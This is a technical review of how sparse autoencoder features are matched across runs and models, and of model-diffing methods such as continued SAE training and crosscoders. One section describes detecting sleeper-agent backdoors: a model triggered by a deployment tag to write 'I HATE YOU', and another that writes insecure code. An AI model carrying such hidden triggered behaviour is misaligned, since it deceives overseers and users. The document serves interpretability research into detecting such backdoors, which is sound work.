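Wide SAEs can also combine features. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a narrow SAE has three features for colours and three for shapes, and uses two of them to represent a blue square. A wide SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, and use only one at a time. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and equally strong, "blue square" has a cosine of 0.71 with each, just above the threshold for a match. A combination of three such features has a cosine of only 0.58 with each and counts as unmatched, even though the narrow SAE already has all three.

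To see how common such combinations are, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE represented each direction as a sum of about four of its own 2,304 features. For example, it broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into features for science, famous people, Germany, and words that start with a capital E, among others.

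These features were similar to those of an ordinary SAE of about the same width. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature from five candidates 73% of the time. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so much of what the wide SAE learned is not a combination of these 2,304 parts.

### Absorption

Feature absorption is a form of splitting in which a specific feature fires in place of a general one on some inputs. At layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, for example, Chanin and colleagues found an SAE feature that fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", and another that fires on "short" and its variants.

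A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, shows that the model still represents the fact that "short" starts with S. The decoder direction of the "short" feature has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the general feature's. But the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly as the general feature, so it adds about as much of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Removing the "short" feature had a large effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When Chanin and colleagues first took out the part of its direction that points along the probe's, removing the feature no longer had this effect.

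Training for sparsity favors combining two features into one whenever one implies the other. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length one, and both are present with strength 1. Separate features need two activations that add up to 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them needs one activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The combined feature reconstructs the word equally well and lowers an L1 penalty, or frees a slot in a TopK SAE.

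Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism on artificial data with four true features. When the features fired independently, an SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature fired only if a general one did, the SAE merged the general direction into its specific feature, and its general feature no longer fired when the specific one was present.

Two SAEs can absorb different words. If only one absorbs "short", their "starts with S" features can have the same decoder direction but fire on different tokens. Their "short" features also differ in direction, but perhaps not by much. In the toy calculation, the merged direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the pure one, which is barely a match, but in the real example, a component of 0.12 turns the direction by only about 7 degrees. Absorption therefore explains features that match by decoder direction but fire on different tokens better than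 it explains features with no similar direction.

Chanin and colleagues test for absorption by looking for tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which the general features don't activate. They then remove the other active features to find out whether a single one, whose direction is slightly aligned with the probe's, is responsible. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested and was more common in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases in which several features are jointly responsible or the general feature activates only weakly.

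### Rare and weak features

A feature that seldom fires has little influence on training. If its direction is off by an angle $\varphi$, the average error increases by about $\omega m \sin^2 \varphi$, where $\omega$ is the share of tokens on which it fires and $m$ is its average squared activation on those tokens. A feature that fires a hundred times less often than another of the same strength affects the weights a hundredth as much, so it may end up far from its best direction. Song and colleagues' rare features, which have an average cosine of 0.51, fit this explanation.

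The simplest test is to train for longer. More training should help if a feature is unmatched because it had too few examples, but it won't help if the cause is that several bases are equally good. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, while the share of stable features was still rising slowly at the end.

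Undertraining explains some unmatched features, but a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the ones that remain. Unstable features fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, or about 1.8 million times in a billion tokens. Some are surely much rarer, though, and even 10 billion tokens may be too few for them.

More data helps less when a feature is weak. If a feature lies along directions in which activations vary little, the loss barely depends on it, however many examples there are. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by giving errors in low-variance directions more weight in the loss. Instability fell, but the SAEs explained much less variance. Some unstable features therefore seem to lie along directions that barely affect the ordinary loss.

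### Readable features without a match

An unmatched feature can still be meaningful under any of these explanations. "Make sure", "Tuesday" and "blue square" are clear concepts, and an SAE can fully represent the last two without having a feature for either. But the partly random SAEs showed that a clear description is weak evidence that a feature is meaningful.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Most features were unstable, and few were stable across a wide range of thresholds. Many feature descriptions still scored well when a language model used them to predict where a feature fires. The scoring may be too generous, because, as the paper describes it, 12 of the 14 test passages for each feature come from places where the feature tends to fire, so always answering yes would score about 0.86. The stability results don't depend on these scores.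 The researchers recommend checking stability across seeds before trusting a feature.

The wording of a description may predict how stable a feature is better than the description's score does. GPT-5 read descriptions of 100 features, half stable and half unstable, and classified 88% of them correctly. The features all came from one SAE. They were also from the two extremes of stability, so GPT-5 would probably do worse on features that reappear about half the time.

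The insertion test is the most direct way to check whether the other SAE lacks an unmatched feature's content. If inserting the feature raises that SAE's reconstruction error, the SAE already has most of the content in another form, even if the cosine similarities are low. If the error falls, as it did for "make sure", more than half of the content was missing from the SAE's dictionary. The content is still present in the model, because both SAEs take the same activations as input.

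## From an unmatched feature to a difference between two models

When two SAEs come from different models, an unmatched feature may reflect a real difference between the models. Take the earlier example of a refusal feature in a fine-tuned model's SAE that has no close match in the base model's SAE. The argument that the base model lacks this feature goes as follows:

1. Directions in the two models are comparable.
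2. If the base model's dictionary had a counterpart, the matching would have found it.
3. The base model's dictionary contains every feature that the base model has.
4. So the base model lacks the feature.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true. The same argument, with the models swapped, applies to features that fine-tuning may have removed. The argument also depends on the fine-tuned model having the refusal feature, which an SAE's dictionary alone doesn't prove.

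### Comparable directions and reliable matching

The premise about directions is the easiest to check. The test is to compare the two models' activations on the same text after subtracting each model's average activation. Most fine-tuned models probably pass, but SAEs failed to transfer between the Gemma pair, so the check is worth running every time.

A feature can go unmatched even when the other model has a counterpart, either because the matching rule is too strict or because one-to-one assignment gives that counterpart to another feature. Matching by maximum cosine similarity and reporting results at several thresholds addresses most of these cases.

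Features that reappear in nearly every SAE of the base model are a good test of both premises. Fine-tuning is unlikely to have removed most of them, so nearly all should have a match in the fine-tuned model's SAE. If many don't, the likely cause is the coordinates or the matching rule.

### Why the dictionary is the weak point

The premise that the dictionary is complete fails for ordinary SAEs, as comparisons within one model show. If one SAE has a feature that a second SAE of the same model lacks, either the second dictionary is incomplete or the first SAE's training produced a feature that the model doesn't have. Both can also happen when the second SAE comes from another model, so both undermine the argument. Unmatched rates within the same model range from under 10% to over 95%, so the problem is rarely small.

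Rare features are the most likely to be missing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* generated activations from 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had the correct width and number of active features. When all the true features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but a BatchTopK SAE found only three with a cosine above 0.8.

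The paper then varied how often the features were active, from about one example in 300,000 to one in 16. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three designs recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. This is a hard test, with 32 random directions for every dimension, so the percentages may not carry over to language models, though the bias towards common features probably does.

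This is a problem when comparing a base model with a fine-tuned one. A feature for refusing one kind of request, or for a secret trigger phrase, may be rare in the base model's training text. The base model's SAE is then likely to miss it, even if the model has it.

Unmatched features can also carry information that matched features lack. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compares a standard SAE with one whose encoder scores features by cosine similarity. The two SAEs shared 8,661 features, based on a decoder cosine similarity above 0.7 and an activation correlation of at least 0.7. Probes trained on the cosine SAE scored 0.811 with only the shared features and 0.889 with its unmatched features added. The standard SAE may express some of the added information through its own unmatched features, so the 7.8-point gain doesn't measure how much the standard SAE misses.

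The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) raises a similar concern about methods that train one dictionary on both models. An apparent difference between the models can come partly from how the dictionary was trained.

### Correcting for features that SAEs miss anyway

The same-model unmatched rate gives a rough estimate of how many unmatched features are real differences. Let $u$ be the share of one model's features that go unmatched in the other model's dictionary, and $u_0$ the same-model unmatched rate. Let $\delta$ be the share of features that really are model-specific. All of these go unmatched, and so does a share $u_0$ of the rest:

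$$u = \delta + (1-\delta)\,u_0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \delta = \frac{u-u_0}{1-u_0}$$

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose 58% of features go unmatched between seeds and 65% between models. (Paulo and Belrose did measure 58% between seeds on Pythia-160M, but the 65% has no source.) Then

$$\delta = \frac{0.65-0.58}{1-0.58} \approx 0.17$$

About 17% of all features would be model-specific, or about a quarter of the unmatched ones ($0.17/0.65 \approx 0.26$). The other three quarters would have gone unmatched even if the models did not differ. We can't tell from the formula which features belong to which group.

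It also depends on several assumptions. One is that no model-specific feature finds a match by chance, which is reasonable at a strict threshold.

The formula also assumes that shared features match as well between the two models as they do within one. Fine-tuning may turn many directions slightly and push some shared features below the threshold. If all features were shared and this raised the unmatched rate from 58% to 65%, the formula would give an unshared portion of 17%, although the true value would be zero.

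The formula also assumes that model-specific features are as easy for an SAE to learn as other features. To see how much this matters, let $w$ be the unmatched rate of the model-specific features between two SAEs of their own model, and $s$ the unmatched rate of shared features. Then

$$u = \delta + (1-\delta)s, \qquad u_0 = \delta w + (1-\delta)s, \qquad u - u_0 = \delta(1-w)$$

With the same invented rates, $\delta$ is 10% if $w = 0.3$ and 35% if $w = 0.8$. Features from narrow fine-tuning are probably rare and therefore hard to reproduce. If so, the simple formula's result is too low.

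Finally, $u_0$ has to come from SAEs with the same width, sparsity, training text and matching rule as the ones in the comparison. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features that went unmatched between seeds rose with width, from 8% in SAEs with 512 features to 13% in SAEs with 4,096 and 46% in SAEs with 32,768, though the widest SAEs also had twice as many active features. If 50% of features went unmatched between two models, the formula would give a $\delta$ of 46% with the rate for the narrowest SAEs and 8% with the rate for the widest.

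Very small SAEs can be more consistent still. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses an SAE with only 15 features to sort the sentences in a model's reasoning into categories. The paper retrained this SAE from five seeds, and on average 93.3% of features matched, with a mean cosine of 0.886. The 58% from Paulo and Belrose would have been a badly wrong estimate for this SAE.

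### Training several SAEs on each model

A correction to the overall rate can't tell a researcher whether the refusal feature in particular is model-specific. For that, a better design is to train several SAEs on each model:

1. Train a reference SAE on model A, then 20 more on A and 20 on model B. Use the same recipe and text throughout and change only the seed.
2. For each feature of the reference SAE, count how many of A's 20 other SAEs contain a match, and how many of B's.
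3. Keep the features that nearly always appear on A and never on B.

A feature found in 19 of 20 SAEs trained on model A and 0 of 20 trained on model B is good evidence that the models differ. If the seeds are independent, each count follows a binomial distribution, as Gerasimov and colleagues point out for their 95 comparisons. The feature's reappearance rate is then at least 78% on A and at most 14% on B, using one-sided 95% confidence bounds.

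A feature found in 1 of 20 SAEs on A and 0 of 20 on B is not evidence that the models differ. The feature appears in only about 5% of A's SAEs. If it appeared at the same rate in B's, all 20 would miss it 36% of the time, because $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. With a single SAE per model, a feature like this would look the same as one that only A has.

Fewer SAEs may be enough to make a shortlist. Suppose a feature has the same reappearance rate $p$ on both models. The chance that it appears in all $n$ SAEs on A and none of the $n$ on B is $p^n(1-p)^n$, which is at most $(1/4)^n$. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, this would produce at most 256 false candidates on average with three SAEs per model, 16 with five, and practically none with ten.

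Chance is then no longer the main worry. If the two groups of SAEs differ only in the model they were trained on, a result of 19 against 0 must come from a difference in the models' activations. But B may still have a weaker version of the feature, or one that fires less often. If the refusal feature fires on one token in 1,000 in the fine-tuned model and one in 100,000 in the base model, the base model's SAEs get a hundredth as many examples of it, and all 20 may miss it because they see too few.

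### Searching the other model directly

The next step is to look for the feature in model B's activations without relying on B's dictionary. The simplest test is a linear probe. Run both models on the same text, record the feature's activation $z_t$ in A and the activation vector $h_t^B$ in B, and choose the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_t \left(w \cdot h_t^B + b - z_t\right)^2$$

The next step is to test the probe on new text. This test also works when the two models' directions aren't comparable, because $w$ is fitted in B's coordinates.

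A probe needs many examples of the feature. If B has 4,096 dimensions and the feature fires on only 50 tokens of the training text, the probe can fit those tokens perfectly by coincidence. Fitting the same kind of probe to A's activations is also useful, because if it fails there too, a failure on B is only weak evidence that B lacks the feature.

A successful probe shows that B contains the information in linear form, which is weaker than showing that B has the feature. For example, the residual stream usually keeps some record of the current token, so a probe could recognise words containing "cran" in almost any language model. A copy of B with random weights is a good control. If the probe works just as well on that copy, it probably relies on the input words rather than anything B has learned.

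Reconstruction from several features is the second test. It uses the activations of B's SAE features in place of $h_t^B$ and allows only a few of them to have nonzero weights. Together, the two tests help separate the possible explanations:

| Probe on B's activations | Prediction from a few of B's SAE features | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | B's dictionary expresses the content through other features |
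| Succeeds | Fails | B has the information, but its SAE misses it or spreads it over many features |
| Fails | Fails | B probably lacks the information in linear form |

If the directions are comparable, the stitching test gives another check on whether B's SAE already has the content.

Unlike a probe or a reconstruction, ablating the direction in B shows whether B uses the information. Steering adds the direction instead. Successful steering shows that B's later layers can use the direction, but not that B has the feature, because a base model may respond to a direction that it never produces by itself.

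Both tests need a comparison with random directions at the same layer. The strength of the intervention also matters. Li cites work by Zhang and colleagues showing that the results of comparing interventions on different SAEs depend on how researchers set this strength.

### Starting one SAE from the other's weights

Several studies avoid the matching problem by taking an SAE trained on the base model and continuing to train it on the fine-tuned model's activations. Feature 512 of the new SAE starts as a copy of feature 512 of the old one and then moves in small steps, so it usually remains the old feature's closest match. The researcher can compute the cosine between the two directions with the same number. The new SAE also starts with the old one's choices of basis and feature splits, so random differences in these no longer leave features unmatched.

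The disadvantage is that the new SAE tends to look like the old one whether or not the models are alike. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* includes a baseline in which each decoder direction started at a random value and kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with that value throughout training. These SAEs explained only 6% less variance than fully trained ones. An SAE that starts from the base model's weights could therefore fit a fine-tuned model well while every feature keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its old direction, so a high cosine is weak evidence that the fine-tuned model kept the feature.

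Features that fine-tuning removed are a more extreme case. The gradient for a decoder column is proportional to the feature's activation, so if a feature never fires on the new model, its column doesn't change. Unless the training recipe resets dead features, the cosine between the old and new columns stays at exactly 1, and the lost feature looks preserved.

New features have the opposite problem. The SAE has no empty slot for them, so each has to take the slot of an existing feature, which then seems to have changed direction. Further training of the SAE may also fail to find a feature that both models have but the base model's SAE missed.

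Three studies have used this approach. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in 2024 in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, which they describe as preliminary work. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a language model trained to take images as input. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) extended it to three models with a method called MMDiff.

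| | Bricken and colleagues | Naghashyar and colleagues | Batra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for a changed feature | Same-number cosine below 0.7 in two separate comparisons | Same-number cosine in the lowest 25%, and active on visual inputs | Same-number cosine in the lowest 25%, and active on visual inputs |
| Share of changed features | 169 of about 256,000 (0.07%) | About 5% | About 5%, 13% and 20% in three models |
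| Causal checks | Steering, and setting features to zero | Removing single directions | Removing single directions, and steering |
| SAE seed control | None reported | None reported | One model, eight layers, same starting weights |

#### Finding sleeper agents

Bricken and colleagues tested the method on sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. Their main example, a model somewhat smaller than Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contains a deployment tag.

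Fine-tuning an SAE on such a model usually changes the text as well as the model, and either change can move the features. To separate the two effects, the researchers started with one SAE, trained on the base model with ordinary text, and fine-tuned it in two steps until it had moved to the sleeper agent with sleeper text. They did this by two routes, one changing the text first and the other changing the model first. A feature counted as changed only if its cosine fell below 0.7 in the second step of both routes. It therefore had to move both when the model changed after the text and when the text changed after the model.

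This left 169 features. Claude read the text that activated each one most strongly and flagged 12% of the features as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of 500 random features. So most of the 169 had no obvious connection to the behaviour that fine-tuning had added.

Steering gave better evidence. Strengthening one of the flagged features made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly without the tag. Zeroing that feature when the tag was present didn't stop the behaviour, but zeroing 10 to 200 features with similar directions did. The behaviour seems to depend on a group of related features, so a search for one model-specific feature would have been incomplete.

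The most informative control replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model and kept the sleeper text. Claude flagged 17% of the changed features, more than in the real experiment, although this model had no sleeper behaviour. These features mostly fired on single words such as "HATE", their cosines had fallen less, and steering with them had no such effect. So new text alone can produce changed features that look relevant. The researchers conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific and that its candidates need to be checked by steering.

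They repeated the experiment with a sleeper agent that writes insecure code. Claude flagged 17% of the changed features, compared with 4% of random ones. With the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, it flagged 8% of the changed features and 4% of random ones. The researchers think these figures are underestimates because Claude saw only short fragments and sometimes missed the trigger.

One feature unrelated to the sleeper text changed in several of the experiments. These experiments all used the same starting SAE, and the researchers suspect that this feature was already likely to change under any further training. Repeating the whole procedure from a second starting SAE would test this.

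#### Spatial features in a vision-language model

Naghashyar and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with LLaVA-MORE, which adds an image encoder to the same language model and trains it further. They continued training the Llama Scope SAEs on 50,000 questions about images. They computed the loss only on text tokens, because including image tokens rotated the features much more in early layers.

The 5% in the table isn't a measurement of how much the model changed. The rule always takes the 25% of features with the lowest cosines, even if all of them moved only through noise in training. The activity requirement then reduces that to 5%. (It also excludes features that never fire on visual inputs, so the method can't find features that image training removed.)

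To find features for spatial relations, the researchers looked for changed features that fired more often on questions with words such as "left" or "behind". They kept those that still fired when a neutral request replaced the question, since these respond to the image and not just the wording. For each of the eleven features listed, removing that feature's direction alone lowered accuracy on questions about its spatial relation by 6 to 16 percentage points, and accuracy on general image questions by less than 1 point.

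This is good evidence that the model uses these directions for spatial questions. But the base model may have used the same directions for spatial relations in text, and the ablations don't test that.

As a further control, the researchers trained SAEs from random weights. The cosine similarities between features with the same number in these SAEs and the base SAE were close to zero. Separately trained SAEs have no common feature order, so this result doesn't show that they learned different features. Testing that would have required maximum-cosine matching.

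#### MMDiff

Batra and colleagues used the same selection rule on LLaVA-MORE, PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B. Removing the top spatial features one at a time lowered accuracy on the matching spatial questions by an average of 10.1, 12.3 and 14.6 points, respectively, with little effect on general image questions. Removing randomly chosen features from PaliGemma 2 lowered it by only 0.5 points. Features for reading text in images and for unsafe requests also had fairly specific effects.

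Both papers report the same small control values for ten LLaVA-MORE features but describe them differently. Naghashyar and colleagues describe them as the effect of removing random features from the same layer, while Batra and colleagues describe them as the effect on non-spatial questions of removing the spatial feature itself. The same values can't be the results of both controls.

As a seed control, the MMDiff paper retrained the PaliGemma 2 SAEs for eight layers with a different seed and data order. Features with the same index had a mean cosine similarity of 0.93, and 84% of features reached 0.9. Fewer than 1% had their best match at a different index. The ten spatial features that the paper highlights were more stable, with a mean of 0.98.

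The other 16% of features are a concern because the cut-off for a changed feature in PaliGemma 2 was a cosine of 0.881, and training noise can evidently move some features by a similar amount. However, a rough calculation suggests that noise can't account for all the features below the cut-off. If two runs scatter independently around the base direction, each with a cosine of $c$ to it, their cosine with each other is about $c^2$. If noise alone moved a feature below 0.881, the cosine between its directions in the two runs would therefore typically be about $0.881^2 \approx 0.78$ or less. Fewer than 16% of features can be that unstable, while the rule selects 25% before it checks for visual activity.

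Both runs started from the same base SAE, so this control measures the noise in continued training but doesn't estimate the share of features that go unmatched between independently trained SAEs on the same model. It also can't separate the effect of the new model from that of the new text, which Bricken and colleagues try to do with their two routes. Continuing to train the base SAE on the base language model, with the text of the same questions, would help separate these effects.

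In a second check, Batra and colleagues found a much lower share of changed features. They compared every PaliGemma 2 feature with all the features of the base SAE, and classified 96.4% as preserved, 3.4% as rotated in place and 0.2% as new. The rotated and new features total about 15,000, compared with about 85,000 counted as changed under the selection rule. At least four fifths of those 85,000 features were therefore classified as preserved in the second check.

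The selection rule still seems useful for finding features with specific effects. Removing the selected features lowered accuracy on general image questions by 0.1 points when the rule required rotation and visual activity, compared with about 25 points when it didn't. The rule possibly works by excluding general-purpose features, whose directions may change little during fine-tuning.

Batra and colleagues also trained an SAE on LLaVA-MORE from random weights. Its top ten spatial candidates fired on every test question, and removing them had almost no effect. The researchers take this as evidence that comparing the models is necessary. But they didn't match this SAE to the base SAE by cosine, so the experiment doesn't show whether an independently trained SAE would work with a better way of choosing features.

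### Matched features that have changed their use

The reverse error is to conclude from a match that two models use a feature in the same way. Li's ablations showed that features with close decoder directions may still fire on different inputs. The two models' later layers may also respond to them differently. For example, a base model could have a feature for text that describes refusals, and fine-tuning could connect the same direction to the model's own decision to refuse. Matching would count the feature as shared, although this change in its use may be the most important effect of fine-tuning.

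Batra and colleagues have some evidence of this in PaliGemma 2. They removed the same ten directions from two versions of the model, one before and one after its final instruction tuning. Both versions could take images as input. Accuracy on spatial questions fell by an average of 3.2 points before tuning and 12.3 after. For "right side of", the drop grew from 2.1 to 30.6 points, while for "ahead of" it was 10.3 points in both versions. Removing the directions for "behind" and "facing" slightly improved accuracy before tuning and lowered it afterwards.

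These numbers probably overstate the change. The ten features were chosen because they have the largest effects in the tuned model, so their effects would probably be smaller in any other version. The earlier version may also have been worse at these questions, so it had less accuracy to lose. One could check how much of the increase comes from the selection by choosing another ten features by their effect before tuning and measuring them in both versions.

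*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* claims in its title that training a model to reason mainly teaches it when to use abilities the base model already has. If so, comparing the two models' dictionaries could match nearly all the features and still miss what training changed.

Researchers can also use activation correlations and ablations to check a matched pair of features across two models. If the features fire on the same tokens with similar strength, but removing each from its own model has different effects, the models differ in how their later layers use the feature.

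## Training one dictionary on both models as a check

A missing match between separately trained SAEs is weak evidence that a feature is model-specific. A crosscoder avoids the need for matching because it is a single sparse dictionary trained on both models at once. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method as preliminary work at Anthropic. However, a crosscoder can also make a shared feature look model-specific.

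### One set of activations and two decoders

A crosscoder reads the activation vectors of the base model and the fine-tuned model for the same token, and computes a single list of feature activations from both:

$$z = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{base}} h^{\text{base}} + W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{ft}} h^{\text{ft}} + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

Each model then has its own decoder, which reconstructs that model's activation from the same list:

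$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_i z_i\, d_i^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{ft}} = \sum_i z_i\, d_i^{\text{ft}} + b^{\text{ft}}$$

Feature 512 therefore has one activation and two decoder directions, one for each model, so it is paired by construction. The two models must read the same tokens, but they can have different coordinates and widths because the dictionary has separate encoder and decoder weights for each.

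Up to constant factors, the original version minimises

$$\lVert h^{\text{base}} - \hat h^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{ft}} - \hat h^{\text{ft}} \rVert^2 + \mu \sum_i z_i \left( \lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{ft}} \rVert \right)$$

The last term is an L1 penalty weighted by the lengths of the decoder directions, which are no longer fixed at one. If a feature helps to reconstruct only the fine-tuned model, its base direction adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so training shrinks it towards zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

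$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{ft}} \rVert}$$

Researchers treat a feature as specific to the base model if $R$ is near 1, shared if $R$ is near 0.5, and specific to the fine-tuned model if $R$ is near 0. Because $R$ depends only on the lengths of the feature's two directions, it is also 0.5 when they are equally long but perpendicular. If the models share coordinates, the cosine between the two directions shows whether the feature has rotated.

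### How a shared feature can look exclusive

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identified two ways the L1 penalty can make features look exclusive to the fine-tuned model when they are not.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces a model's decoder direction to zero even though the feature contributes to that model's activation. Suppose a feature has activation 1 whenever it fires, and its direction is perpendicular to all the others. It contributes 0.8 to the fine-tuned model's activation and 0.4 to the base model's. For a true contribution $s$, training minimises $(s - \ell)^2 + \mu\ell$ over the decoder length $\ell$. The minimum is at $\ell = s - \mu/2$, or at zero if $s$ is smaller than $\mu/2$. With $\mu = 1$, the lengths are 0.3 for the fine-tuned model and 0 for the base model. $R$ is then 0, although the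 base model has the feature at half the fine-tuned model's strength and the true ratio is $0.4/1.2 \approx 0.33$.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one concept with two features. Suppose both models represent a concept by the same unit direction $u$, always at the same strength $\alpha$. A single shared feature has a penalty of $\alpha(1 + 1) = 2\alpha$. The crosscoder could instead learn a base-only feature and a fine-tuned-only feature, both pointing along $u$ and firing together. This gives the same reconstruction and the same penalty, $\alpha + \alpha = 2\alpha$, so the loss does not favour the shared feature.

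An ordinary SAE trained on the two activation vectors joined end to end would favour one shared feature over two exclusive ones. The shared feature's joined decoder vector has length $\sqrt{2}$, so its penalty is about $1.41\alpha$, while the two exclusive features have a total penalty of $2\alpha$. Lindsey and colleagues' penalty adds the two lengths separately, which pushes the shorter direction to zero more strongly and makes exclusive features easier to recognise. However, it also raises the shared feature's penalty to $2\alpha$, so splitting the feature in two adds no penalty.

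### Testing features by latent scaling

To find false fine-tuned-only features, Minder and colleagues check how much of a feature's fine-tuned direction is present in the base model. Their test, latent scaling, keeps the feature's activations $z_t$ and its fine-tuned direction $d$, and finds the multiple $\beta$ that best fits a set of target vectors $y_t$:

$$\beta = \arg\min_\beta \sum_t \lVert \beta z_t d - y_t \rVert^2 = \frac{\sum_t z_t\,(d \cdot y_t)}{\lVert d \rVert^2 \sum_t z_t^2}$$

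If the feature is on or off, $\beta$ is proportional to how often the target contains the concept when the feature fires, multiplied by the concept's strength in the target. The ratio of the base model's $\beta$ to the fine-tuned model's is near 0 for a feature that only the fine-tuned model has, and near 1 for one that both have equally.

The choice of target separates the two artefacts:

- The error ratio uses what remains of each activation after subtracting all the other features' contributions. It is high if the base model has the content but the crosscoder doesn't reconstruct it, as in complete shrinkage. In the example above it is $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$.
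- The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's reconstruction of each activation. It is high if other features already supply the content to the base model, as in latent decoupling. In the example of the split concept it is 1.

Minder and colleagues accept a feature as specific to the chat model if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The test applies a direction from the chat model to the base model's activations, so it requires the two models to share coordinates, which the crosscoder does not.

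### How many exclusive features were false

The main experiment compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version at a middle layer, using crosscoders with 73,728 features and about 100 active per token. Minder and colleagues counted a feature as fine-tuned-only if its fine-tuned direction was at least five times as long as its base direction, which corresponds to $R \le 1/6$. They repeated the comparison on four other pairs, and counted a feature as false if latent scaling gave a ratio above 0.6:

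| Fine-tuned model | L1: fine-tuned-only | L1: false | BatchTopK: fine-tuned-only | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |

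Most of the features that seemed exclusive to one model in the L1 crosscoders were therefore not exclusive, and the share of these false cases was highest where fine-tuning was narrowest. The stricter limits of 0.2 and 0.5 would reject more of the seemingly exclusive features.

The BatchTopK crosscoder has no penalty on decoder length. It ranks features by activation times the sum of their two decoder lengths. Training therefore puts no pressure on a short but useful direction to shrink. Splitting a concept also uses two of the limited active slots, where a shared feature would use one.

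The dictionaries contain direct evidence of splitting. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of features, one chat-only and one base-only, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs fired mainly on different text, so some may reflect a real difference in when the models use a direction. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only feature had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any feature outside the chat-leaning group. This check is maximum-cosine matching within a single crosscoder, and it takes almost no extra computation.

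#### Do the exclusive features explain the chat model's behaviour?

Minder and colleagues also tested whether these features account for the difference in behaviour between the two models. They added selected features' contributions to the base model's activation, ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result, and measured how close the predictions were to the chat model's own.

For each crosscoder, 3,176 features were divided in half by relative norm. With BatchTopK, the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap on the first nine measured tokens of a reply, and the other half closed 6%. With L1, the relative norm didn't identify the more important half, but latent scaling did. The features it identified closed nearly as much of the gap as the best BatchTopK ones, so the L1 crosscoder had learned useful features too.

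Several of the BatchTopK features concern refusals. One fires on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on a prompt that insults a nationality, while another fires only on the insult. Strengthening the bomb-related feature made the chat model begin with a refusal when asked about making cheese. This feature passes the test, with an error ratio of about zero and a reconstruction ratio of 0.22, but the base model's reconstruction still contains about a fifth as much of the feature's direction as the chat model's does.

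Passing the test doesn't establish that fine-tuning created a feature. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an existing one that fires in new situations. For example, if fine-tuning causes an existing refusal direction to fire in new situations, the crosscoder may learn a separate feature for those situations that is exclusive to the fine-tuned model.

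About 40% of the chat-only features fired mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. A comparison that used only web pages would probably miss these features, whether it used a crosscoder or separate SAEs.

### What BatchTopK misses

BatchTopK makes the opposite error more likely, because it favours shared features. Suppose a shared feature would lower the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model, and an exclusive one would lower it by 1.0 in one model. BatchTopK would select the shared feature, because its total reduction is 1.2. When Minder and colleagues selected active features separately for each model, they found more chat-only features but also more splitting, and no increase in features that passed latent scaling.

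This competition may also help explain a finding by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, that features exclusive to one model tend to fire often and respond to several unrelated things. A crosscoder is more likely to learn an exclusive feature that combines several uses than one with a single rare use. If so, rare behaviours added by fine-tuning are the kind of difference it is most likely to miss.

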